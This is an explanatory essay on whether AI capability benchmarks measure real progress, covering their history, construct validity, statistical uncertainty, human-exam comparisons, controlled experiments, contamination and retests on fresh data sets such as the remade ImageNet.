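# Do AI capability tests measure real progress, and whose aims do they serve?

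## What does an AI capability score claim to show?

AI capability tests are standardised examinations for AI systems. Developers, researchers and governments use them to compare systems and judge how fast the field is moving, and most public statements about AI progress are based on their results. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. The scoring rule produces a metric, usually the share of items the system gets right. MMLU, a well-known benchmark for language models (the systems behind chatbots), has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level, so a model that answers 11,234 correctly scores 80%. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score.

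Capability scores matter beyond AI research. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that technology executives quote their results on the MMLU benchmark to shareholders. Regulators also use benchmarks. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act lists them among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the high-risk class have many more obligations.

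Executives and regulators want to know a system's capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions. A score records what the system did on one occasion, under one test set-up, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that the testers gave it. A model that may run code and work on each problem for an hour is taking a different test from a model that must answer at once, even when the items are identical. This difference is easy to overlook when scores are gathered from several sources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale, notes that the scores it collected from external sources were generally not produced with the same scaffold (the software around the model) for every model on a benchmark.

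### How shared tests came to organise the field

For its first three decades, AI research had little of this testing apparatus. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on interviews and archives, reports that the field's main patron, the US defence research agency DARPA, gave large grants to a small elite with few conditions. Researchers demonstrated their work on "toy problems" such as simulated worlds of blocks, and success there rarely carried over to harder problems. By the late 1980s, results had fallen short of what was promised and funding was shrinking.

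In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a contest. Teams would compete for the highest accuracy on data they had not seen, the winner would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first one in 1987, on speech recognition, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University sent a system that worked from explicit rules. The firm BBN Technologies sent a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that theory-minded linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won by a little. The next year, with five more teams invited, it won decisively. (In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the 1987 result helps to bring on the funding drought. Koch and Peterson treat the contest as DARPA's response to a drought already under way, which fits better with a proposal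 from 1985.)

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, curated the shared speech data. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on machine learning data, describes an early example called TIMIT, which first came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. Each of its 630 speakers read ten sentences. TIMIT already had the division that still defines machine learning tests, between training data, which developers may use as they like, and test data, which determines the score. The chapter also quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church as saying that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon running their own every hour.

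The practice spread from speech to images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test items. In February 1999, error rates on its informal leaderboard ranged from 12% for the simplest method down to 0.7%. Many ordinary neural networks now get below 0.5%, and MNIST is saturated, meaning that top systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. ImageNet was far larger. Its yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other methods by a wide margin and set off the deep learning boom. According to Hardt's essay, the one robust product of benchmarks in this period was the ranking of models, which carried over from one data set to another much better than the scores did.

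Language models disrupt this arrangement because they train on huge, lightly filtered collections of web text whose contents outsiders do not know. If a web page reproduces a benchmark's questions and answers, a model trained on that page may recall an answer it could not have worked out. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, that tests volunteers' models on sealed data with common metrics and scoring. The speech evaluations of the 1980s worked in much the same way.

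Benchmarks are also saturating faster. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that remained difficult for models for a remarkably long time, as "clearly saturated". By August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* referred in the past tense to the time-horizon measure of METR, an evaluation organisation. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate.) Test builders have responded with longer and messier work for agents, meaning models that act through software over many steps. MirrorCode requires models to write large software packages from scratch. Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelancing platforms, and human graders compare the AI's deliverables with a person's. Epoch AI's author also expresses a liking for Andon Café,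 a real café that an AI agent owns and runs, though a single café is closer to a case study than to a benchmark.

### From answers to ability

Suppose a laboratory announces that its model got 83% on GPQA. The score measures how the model did on a few hundred multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Almost all readers go on to infer that the model can answer graduate-level science questions, then that it can reason and, if last year's model got 60%, that AI is progressing. Each inference may be sound, but it needs support beyond the score.

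Concluding from a model's answers to a set of test items that it has a skill means assuming that the items are a fair sample of the questions the skill covers, that the model had not seen them before, and that it would do about as well on another day. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Salaudeen and colleagues credit GPQA for its expert question writers but note that the selection may leave out relevant topics and skew the balance between subfields. A multiple-choice test also gives no direct evidence of how a model would do without the options, so saying that it "can answer graduate-level questions" claims more than saying that it "can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions".

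Reasoning is harder to infer from a score, because nobody can observe it directly. It is a construct, the ability a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that ability. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. We make a modest inference if we conclude that it will also do well on textbook linear algebra, and anyone with the textbook can check it. We make a much larger one if we conclude that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. To support the larger inference, the Olympiad score should correlate with other measures of reasoning, but not with things that are supposed to be different, such as memorisation or verbal fluency. Their paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only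 a principle for making inferences." So the same 83% can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one, and whether GPQA is valid depends on the claim it is used to support.

Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen argued in 2007 that prediction alone can justify a test, even if the construct it measures is left undefined, and Salaudeen and colleagues largely adopt their argument. If Olympiad scores reliably predict performance in college linear algebra, a user who cares about linear algebra can rely on them without deciding what "mathematical reasoning" means. This is probably the best short defence of benchmarks, and it is enough for much of their everyday use. It does require external validity, the degree to which a result on a test holds outside it. A primer from the policy group Aspen Digital reports that many leading AI models for dermatology scored highly on a standard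 collection of skin images, but when researchers tried popular models on a different benchmark that separated the results by skin tone, performance fell significantly on darker skin. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*, a PYMNTS article, reports that NIST warned against treating early results from its own sealed tests, which came from a small number of data sets, as a forecast of performance across all real-world uses.

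The claim that "AI is progressing" adds a comparison over time, which requires further assumptions. Old and new models must have been tested under comparable set-ups. The newer model's lead must not come from the questions having had more years to leak into its training data. If the curve is to show a rate of progress, a gain from 40% to 50% must mean something comparable to a gain from 80% to 90%. The benchmarks on the chart must reasonably represent AI as a whole. Developers must also not have prioritized the score over the ability it is meant to measure, which is the worry behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Some errors can instead hide progress, since the curve goes flat on a saturated test whether or not ability is still rising.

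### How much of a gap can chance explain?

A difference between two models' scores may only reflect which questions the test happened to include. Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%) and model B answers 415 (83%). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the 500 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the test's makers might have used. Another draw would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from draw to draw. For a share of correct answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of questions, which gives about 1.8 percentage points for A and 1.7 for B.

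If the two samples are independent, as they would be if each model answered its own 500 questions, the standard errors combine to √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of B's 3-point lead, from a deficit of about 2 points to an advantage of about 8, so the result does not show that B is better.

Usually, though, both models answer the same questions, and this calculation ignores the luck they share in which questions are drawn. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models item by item. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. If d is the number of items that only one model gets right, the standard error of B's lead in this example is √(d − 15²/500)/500. The table shows this standard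 error for three patterns of disagreement, all of which give the same scores of 80% and 83%.

| Items only A got right | Items only B got right | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 83 | 2.45 points | −1.8 to +7.8 |
| 30 | 45 | 1.73 points | −0.4 to +6.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.99 points | +1.1 to +4.9 |

In the top row, the two models' successes are roughly as unrelated as chance would predict, and the result matches the independent case. In the middle row, the results have a correlation of about 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, and the interval narrows but still includes zero. In the bottom row, the models nearly always succeed and fail together, and B's lead is statistically clear.

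The two percentages alone don't show which row applies. Finding out requires the item-by-item results, which is one practical reason for the demand in the title of *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The need for these results also limits what a leaderboard can display. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that one error bar per model cannot in general serve for every comparison, because the right error depends on which two models are being compared.

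Miller also calculates how large a test should be. To detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five, with a 5% rate of false alarms, a benchmark needs about 970 independent items under fairly favorable assumptions (item-by-item comparison, a correlation of 0.5, no randomness in the answers). Miller rounds this up and recommends at least 1,000. Many benchmarks are smaller. HumanEval, a popular programming test, has 164 items, which gives a standard error of about 4 points for a model that solves half of them.

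The standard error also depends on whether the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions grouped by passage into 588 clusters, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

Chance also affects scores because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Reliability, the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, can therefore be poor. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this variation. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going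 from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Averaging cannot remove the luck in the choice of questions, so, as NIST notes, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. B may really be better on these 500 questions even though the evidence does not show which model would do better on another 500.

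None of these statistical ideas is new, and the remedies require few resources by the field's standards. But in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Tracking ability and choosing the measure

Adding a thousand items to a test reduces sampling error, but it does not make the test a measure of reasoning if models can answer the items from memory. Nor does it show whether reasoning about graduate chemistry was the right thing to test. Arguments about AI progress often confuse whether a test measures the ability it names with whether that ability was the one to test. The first is a question about evidence, which experiments can in principle answer. The second involves who chose the measure and for what purpose, which depends on institutions and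 what they value, and even a perfectly accurate test would not answer it.

The DARPA contests show that a score can measure real progress on a test designed to serve its sponsor's aims. Programs were scored on the share of words they transcribed correctly, a crude metric that ignored meaning and idiom, as the people involved knew. According to Koch and Peterson, it nevertheless settled a dispute between rule-based and statistical approaches that years of debate had not. The metric tracked something real, but DARPA had picked the problem for its military and commercial use, decided how to divide it into measurable tasks, and tied grants to the results. ImageNet's makers had other interests. Of the contest's 1,000 classes, 118 were breeds of dog and three were kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), in part because computer vision researchers at the time wanted to get better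 at distinguishing very similar things. A program that climbed the leaderboard had become better at sorting the photographs, but the makers' choices determined what those photographs showed.

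## Do the tests measure the abilities they are named after?

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) traces how the claims made for benchmarks grew. MNIST and ImageNet were introduced as datasets or databases. In 2020, MMLU was presented as a measure of the knowledge a model had picked up in training. The developers of MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024, described MMLU and two other tests as measures of "general intelligence", a claim that none of those tests' own developers had made. In Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that an AI system can surpass people on a benchmark named after a general ability without surpassing them at that ability.

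### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how carefully benchmark makers connect these names to their tests. The researchers began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those for relevance and passed 522. Human experts read the 522 and kept 445, each of which presented a new or substantially changed benchmark with results for language models.

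Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers using a 21-item questionnaire. They recorded which ability each benchmark targets, whether its makers define that ability, which tasks they use to measure it, how they chose and scored the test items, and what evidence they offer that the score means what they claim.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which researchers define in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling, which means using data that is easily available, supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. (The review's recommendations give 27.0% as the figure for all convenience sampling, so the total is either 27% or 39%.) Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty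 estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

Convenience sampling can distort a score in ways that are hard to notice. AIME, an American mathematics contest that bars calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark that borrows AIME questions is therefore a poor test of how well a model handles large numbers, which Bean and colleagues identify as a weakness of language models.

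The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The reviewers judged a paper's claims consistent with the scope of its own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, an appendix result that deserves more attention than it got. Benchmark makers seem to rarely claim more than their definitions allow. Problems arise from loose definitions and from readers who know only the benchmark's name.

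Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, which they try out on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems in mathematics.

| Recommendation | What the makers should do | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | State what the test covers and omits, and measure sub-skills separately | Clear scope, but reading and logic share one score |
| Measure only that ability | Control for side demands, such as strict answer formats | Arithmetic can affect scores; a calculator is not built in |
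| Use representative items | Sample the range of possible tasks on purpose and check quality | Varied items that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what changed and compare results with the original | All items are new |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaks and hold some items back | Needs held-out items; scores drop on similar new questions |
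| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Reports several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from the ability or from something else | No analysis in the original paper |
| Justify validity | Argue from the definition to the tasks, the scoring and real uses | Says how it differs from other maths sets, less about how maths relates to logic |

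They judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics questions, but they doubt its makers' move from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning".

### What would make it a test of reasoning?

Psychologists have two well-known accounts of what makes a test measure an ability, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct, such as reasoning ability, gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by checking whether those relations hold. For a benchmark called "reasoning", they might expect scores to fall as problems need more steps and to hold steady when someone changes the names in a problem. Scores should also correlate with other measures of reasoning but not with measures of memorisation.

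Some of these checks are much more useful than others. Sühr and colleagues imagine a hard multiple-choice test, "IntelliBench", whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, agreement with them counts against IntelliBench. The correlation could also arise because bigger models with more training data tend to do better on most tests. A useful prediction would probably fail if the theory were false. A better prediction is that a model's score will hold steady when only the names in the problems change, because a model that had memorised the problems might well fail it.

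Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the network as a definition of validity in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations are at most evidence of this. Suppose model B beats model A on the reasoning benchmark. For the benchmark to be valid in this sense, these systems must have something that deserves the name "reasoning", and B must have won because it has more of it. If B won because its training data contained more puzzles of the same type, the benchmark has failed as a measure of reasoning. The correlations in the network might still all be as expected, because the larger training set could have raised B's scores on the other reasoning tests too.

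The causal view is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a model can reason. It also explains why the source of a gain matters to claims about progress, since familiarity with a type of puzzle stops helping when the puzzles change. But its standard may be impossible to meet. If "reasoning" turns out to be a loose family of skills, no test can be valid for it, however useful the test is. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) avoid this problem by treating validity as a property of how a score is interpreted. The psychologist Samuel Messick, who worked in the same tradition, also counted a test's consequences as part of its validity. On Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, researchers have to write down the assumptions that connect a score to a conclusion, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion where the evidence is weak.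 For the reasoning benchmark, one assumption would be that its puzzles cover what the theory counts as reasoning (content validity), and another that models would rank similarly on other reasonable versions of the test.

### Exams written for people

US states use the bar exam to decide who may practise law, though it covers only a small part of a lawyer's work. This works because people who pass tend to have the other abilities the work requires. Nobody memorises millions of pages of cases and commentary, so a candidate who analyses an unfamiliar dispute well has probably understood the law. That candidate can probably also read a client's letter, notice that a document is missing and refrain from inventing a precedent, even if the exam never tests these skills. When a language model passes, each of these inferences needs separate evidence.

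Part of what is missing is measurement invariance, a term from psychometrics, the study of measuring mental traits. A test has this property across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the ability, y is a level of it and g is the group.

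Sühr and colleagues use a simple model in which the score on item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

The loading λ_i is how strongly item i is linked to the ability, α_i is a fixed offset, and ε_i is noise. Suppose one bar-exam item asks for a rule of evidence and another asks candidates to apply it to messy facts. Among law graduates, both items may have high loadings, because students tend to learn the rules and their use together. A model trained on law textbooks could have a much higher offset on the recall item than graduates do, whatever its skill at applying the law. It could then match a graduate's total score with less of the ability the examiners care about.

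When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), the legal scholar Eric Martínez found that this ranking came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall among first-time takers, and at about the 42nd on the essays. Among people who had passed, his estimates were about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

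Most of that drop comes from the choice of comparison group, which would have misled readers just as much if the candidate had been human. The weak essays are more relevant to the problem of invariance, since writing legal analysis is closer to a lawyer's work than choosing among four options, but they are only a hint, because some people have the same profile. Far stronger models have replaced GPT-4, so its percentiles are out of date, but a higher percentile wouldn't show how else a model would behave in a law office. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

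Most direct tests of invariance between people and models come from personality research. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk-preference tests and compared the results with those from large human samples. Between 81% and 90% of the variation among models came from a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question, compared with 9% to 16% among people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with statements of a trait and also with statements of its opposite. Their answers could still score well on a standard check of internal consistency. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests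 Work for Large Language Models?*, tried human tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models. They found moderate reliability but concluded that researchers cannot use the tests on models without adapting them.

These results do not carry over neatly to exams, because exam questions have right answers and a model can't pass the bar exam by agreeing with everything. But the personality studies do show that a human test can give a machine orderly scores that mean something different from the same scores for a person. Finding out whether this happens with a given ability test requires separate study, and a high score alone can't settle it.

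Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer can raise a model's simple average score more by training it on law than on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that it would be absurd to say the extra law training had made the model more intelligent.

Some researchers start from human abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who did their work at Google DeepMind, describe AI capabilities in relation to human cognitive abilities because the debate about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) has no clear framework for measuring progress. This is a reasonable approach, since anyone who asks whether machines can do what people do must compare them with people, and machine-only constructs would not provide that comparison. Despite their title, Sühr and colleagues accept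 that human tests can offer valuable insights into what models can do. Their narrower objection is to treating the results as measurements of the same trait in models as in people.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (its competence) from what it does on a given occasion (its performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to AI. Babies seem to know that things fall, because they stare for longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them a puppet stage on which an object floats without support. They still drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands. Other failures do reveal a missing ability. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech raised one,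 Nim Chimpsky, with sign language, but he never acquired its grammar.

High scores can mislead in the same way. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe BERT, a 2018 language model that scored highly on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Three crude rules could account for much of that success, including one that accepted any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

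Many failures come from the test, not the model. GPT-4 once appeared to get worse at a coding task between updates because the scoring method mishandled a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. A wrong answer key can have the same effect, and so can the wording of a prompt. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tried 30 wordings on five cognitive tasks and found that, by one measure, two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, swapped places in the ranking with a probability of 0.16 when the wording changed.

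Firestone proposes "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or give each a task that suits it. For example, image-recognition networks that labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo" had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Many took their answers as proof that they saw nothing like what people see, but when Zhou and Firestone gave people the same images and a short list of labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Other differences remained in fair comparisons. Nine networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone accepted that these networks lacked something, because people and networks chose between the same two answers and the researchers had ruled out sharpness of vision as an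 explanation.

Critics can also unfairly score machines against an inflated picture of human competence, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." People take shortcuts and misread questions too, so a test of whether a model "really" reasons should also be given to people.

### When does a model have a capability?

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea about human abilities, that you can do something if you would succeed if you tried. Because it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, they replace trying with a condition about explanation. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (such as a prompt and a method of sampling answers), it reliably succeeds at X across many questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

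The word "reliably" excludes luck, since a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce a right answer. "Some set of background conditions" means that failure on one bad prompt doesn't prove inability. The condition about explanation deals with accidental success. The example is an invented person, Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen these vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be sorting them by wear, and the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Either way, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

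Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input to find out what an output is directed at. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model following an instruction to always output 57 fails the first check. The evaluator runs many questions under several set-ups, discards the outputs that fail such checks, and counts how often the model succeeds on the rest.

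On this account, showing that a model has a capability is much easier than showing that it lacks one, because one good set-up is enough to establish the capability, while ruling it out would mean trying every set-up. It also follows that when a better prompt raises an old model's score, the testers have found an ability the model already had. A curve that mixes old prompts with new ones can therefore exaggerate progress.

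Throwing away outputs is the part most open to abuse, because a model's defenders could excuse any failure by saying the model wasn't trying. Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to fix the checks in advance, and they advise caution when few outputs remain. They also admit that the checks can't distinguish between two abilities that always lead to the same behaviour, and that they work poorly for some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the input calls for a different output.

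*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) offers engineers a simpler definition, in which a capability is a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This is easier to compute and keeps evaluators from treating a single failed item as a diagnosis. But Kevin would still meet this definition if the evaluators only showed him vases he had memorised.

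### Controlled tests

To check whether tests measure the abilities they are named after, Melanie Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from scientists who study babies and animals and also can't rely on what their subjects say about themselves. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, asks AI evaluators to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, design control experiments to test rival explanations, vary the test items, and investigate how a system gets its answers.

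The classic control experiment tested Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems. A commission concluded in 1904 that Hans's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

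Even specialists can find it hard to think of a good control. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down, and they ran several controls. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed. The first group disputed this explanation with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI evaluation has too little of this back-and-forth.

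Mitchell and Martha Lewis used the method to test a 2023 report that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy. One kind asks what should happen to "pqrs" if "abc" changes to "abd". Mitchell and Lewis shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and told both people and models the new order. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. The design still works on newer models, since anyone can make up another alphabet.

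In a later experiment, Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles from ConceptARC, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The group also asked each solver to state the rule. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models' rule was either wrong or fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was about.

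The 20-point difference needs careful interpretation. The models received the grids as arrays of digits that stood for colours, which may have suggested rules that no person would think of. A rule that fits all the examples is also not exactly a mistake, and people and models don't always report the rule they used. Even so, a benchmark that scored only the finished grids would have given all of those answers full marks.

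## Do the gains survive on fresh and corrected tests?

A test can measure the right ability and still give a wrong score, because models may have seen the questions in training, developers may have tuned their systems on the same questions for years, or the answer key may contain mistakes. Researchers have measured how much this matters directly by retesting models, both on new questions written by the same method and on the old questions with the mistakes corrected. The gains have usually survived, and they have often held up better than the scores themselves.

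### How leaks, overuse and wrong keys change a score

Contamination raises scores. It raises them unequally, since developers train on different data, so it can also change a ranking.

Reusing a test too often raises scores even if none of its questions leak. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a model, and each would answer 80% of an endless supply of similar questions correctly. On a 500-question test, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the best will typically score between 84% and 85%. If the team publishes that version, more than four points of its score are luck and will disappear on new questions. The textbook precaution is to restrict access to the test. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet, where popular ones draw millions of downloads and evaluations, as Hardt notes in the essay for the Max Planck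 Institute for Intelligent Systems.

Wrong answer keys usually lower scores. Take a set of yes-or-no questions in which a share e of the keys is wrong at random, and a model that truly gets a share a of the questions right. Its measured score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, models that truly get 80% and 90% right will score 74% and 82%. They stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks, and even a perfect model can't score above 90%. Scores on this test would level off while the models were still improving.

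Mistakes in real tests are not random, and some raise scores. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and suggested that models whose answers match a wrong answer key may have memorised it. Programming tests run each program through automated checks, and wrong programs can pass if the checks are too lax. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes this fault in the public version of a programming benchmark built by olympiad medallists.

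### Remade image tests

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet's public test photographs for almost a decade, so there was good reason to suspect overuse. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new set had 10,000 images. They also built a set of 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller test with ten classes.

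Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows six of the ImageNet models, ranging from a method that predates deep learning to the best models of the time.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
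| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. Overuse is also an unlikely explanation. The newest models came after the most rounds of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost the most, and in fact they tended to lose slightly less. On ImageNet the relation was roughly

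new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so an improvement from 70% to 80% on the old test corresponds to one from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were simply a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. A decade of improvement on ImageNet was therefore real, but the figure of 83% for the best model depended on how picky people had been when they chose the photographs. This should worry anyone who compares such a figure with a human score.

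Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen moved much further from the original with a data set called ImageNot. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says they made it as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping its size and number of classes. A program picked the images from the web by their captions, without ImageNet's careful human selection. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Hardt and Salaudeen compared six well-known learning algorithms. When trained from scratch on ImageNot, the algorithms ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much. The quality of the methods carried over, since the experiment used no models already trained on ImageNet.

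Results like these support Hardt's view that rankings carry over better than scores. But even rankings become less informative among the highest-scoring models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the ImageNet test images and found that several models already agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Among the best models, gains on the old labels were also a weaker predictor of accuracy on the new ones. Some of those models were probably getting better at predicting the original labellers' habits.

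### Fresh questions for language models

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as ImageNet's, because language model developers don't share one training set as ImageNet's competitors did, and a worse model may score higher just because it was trained more heavily for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on practice material before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

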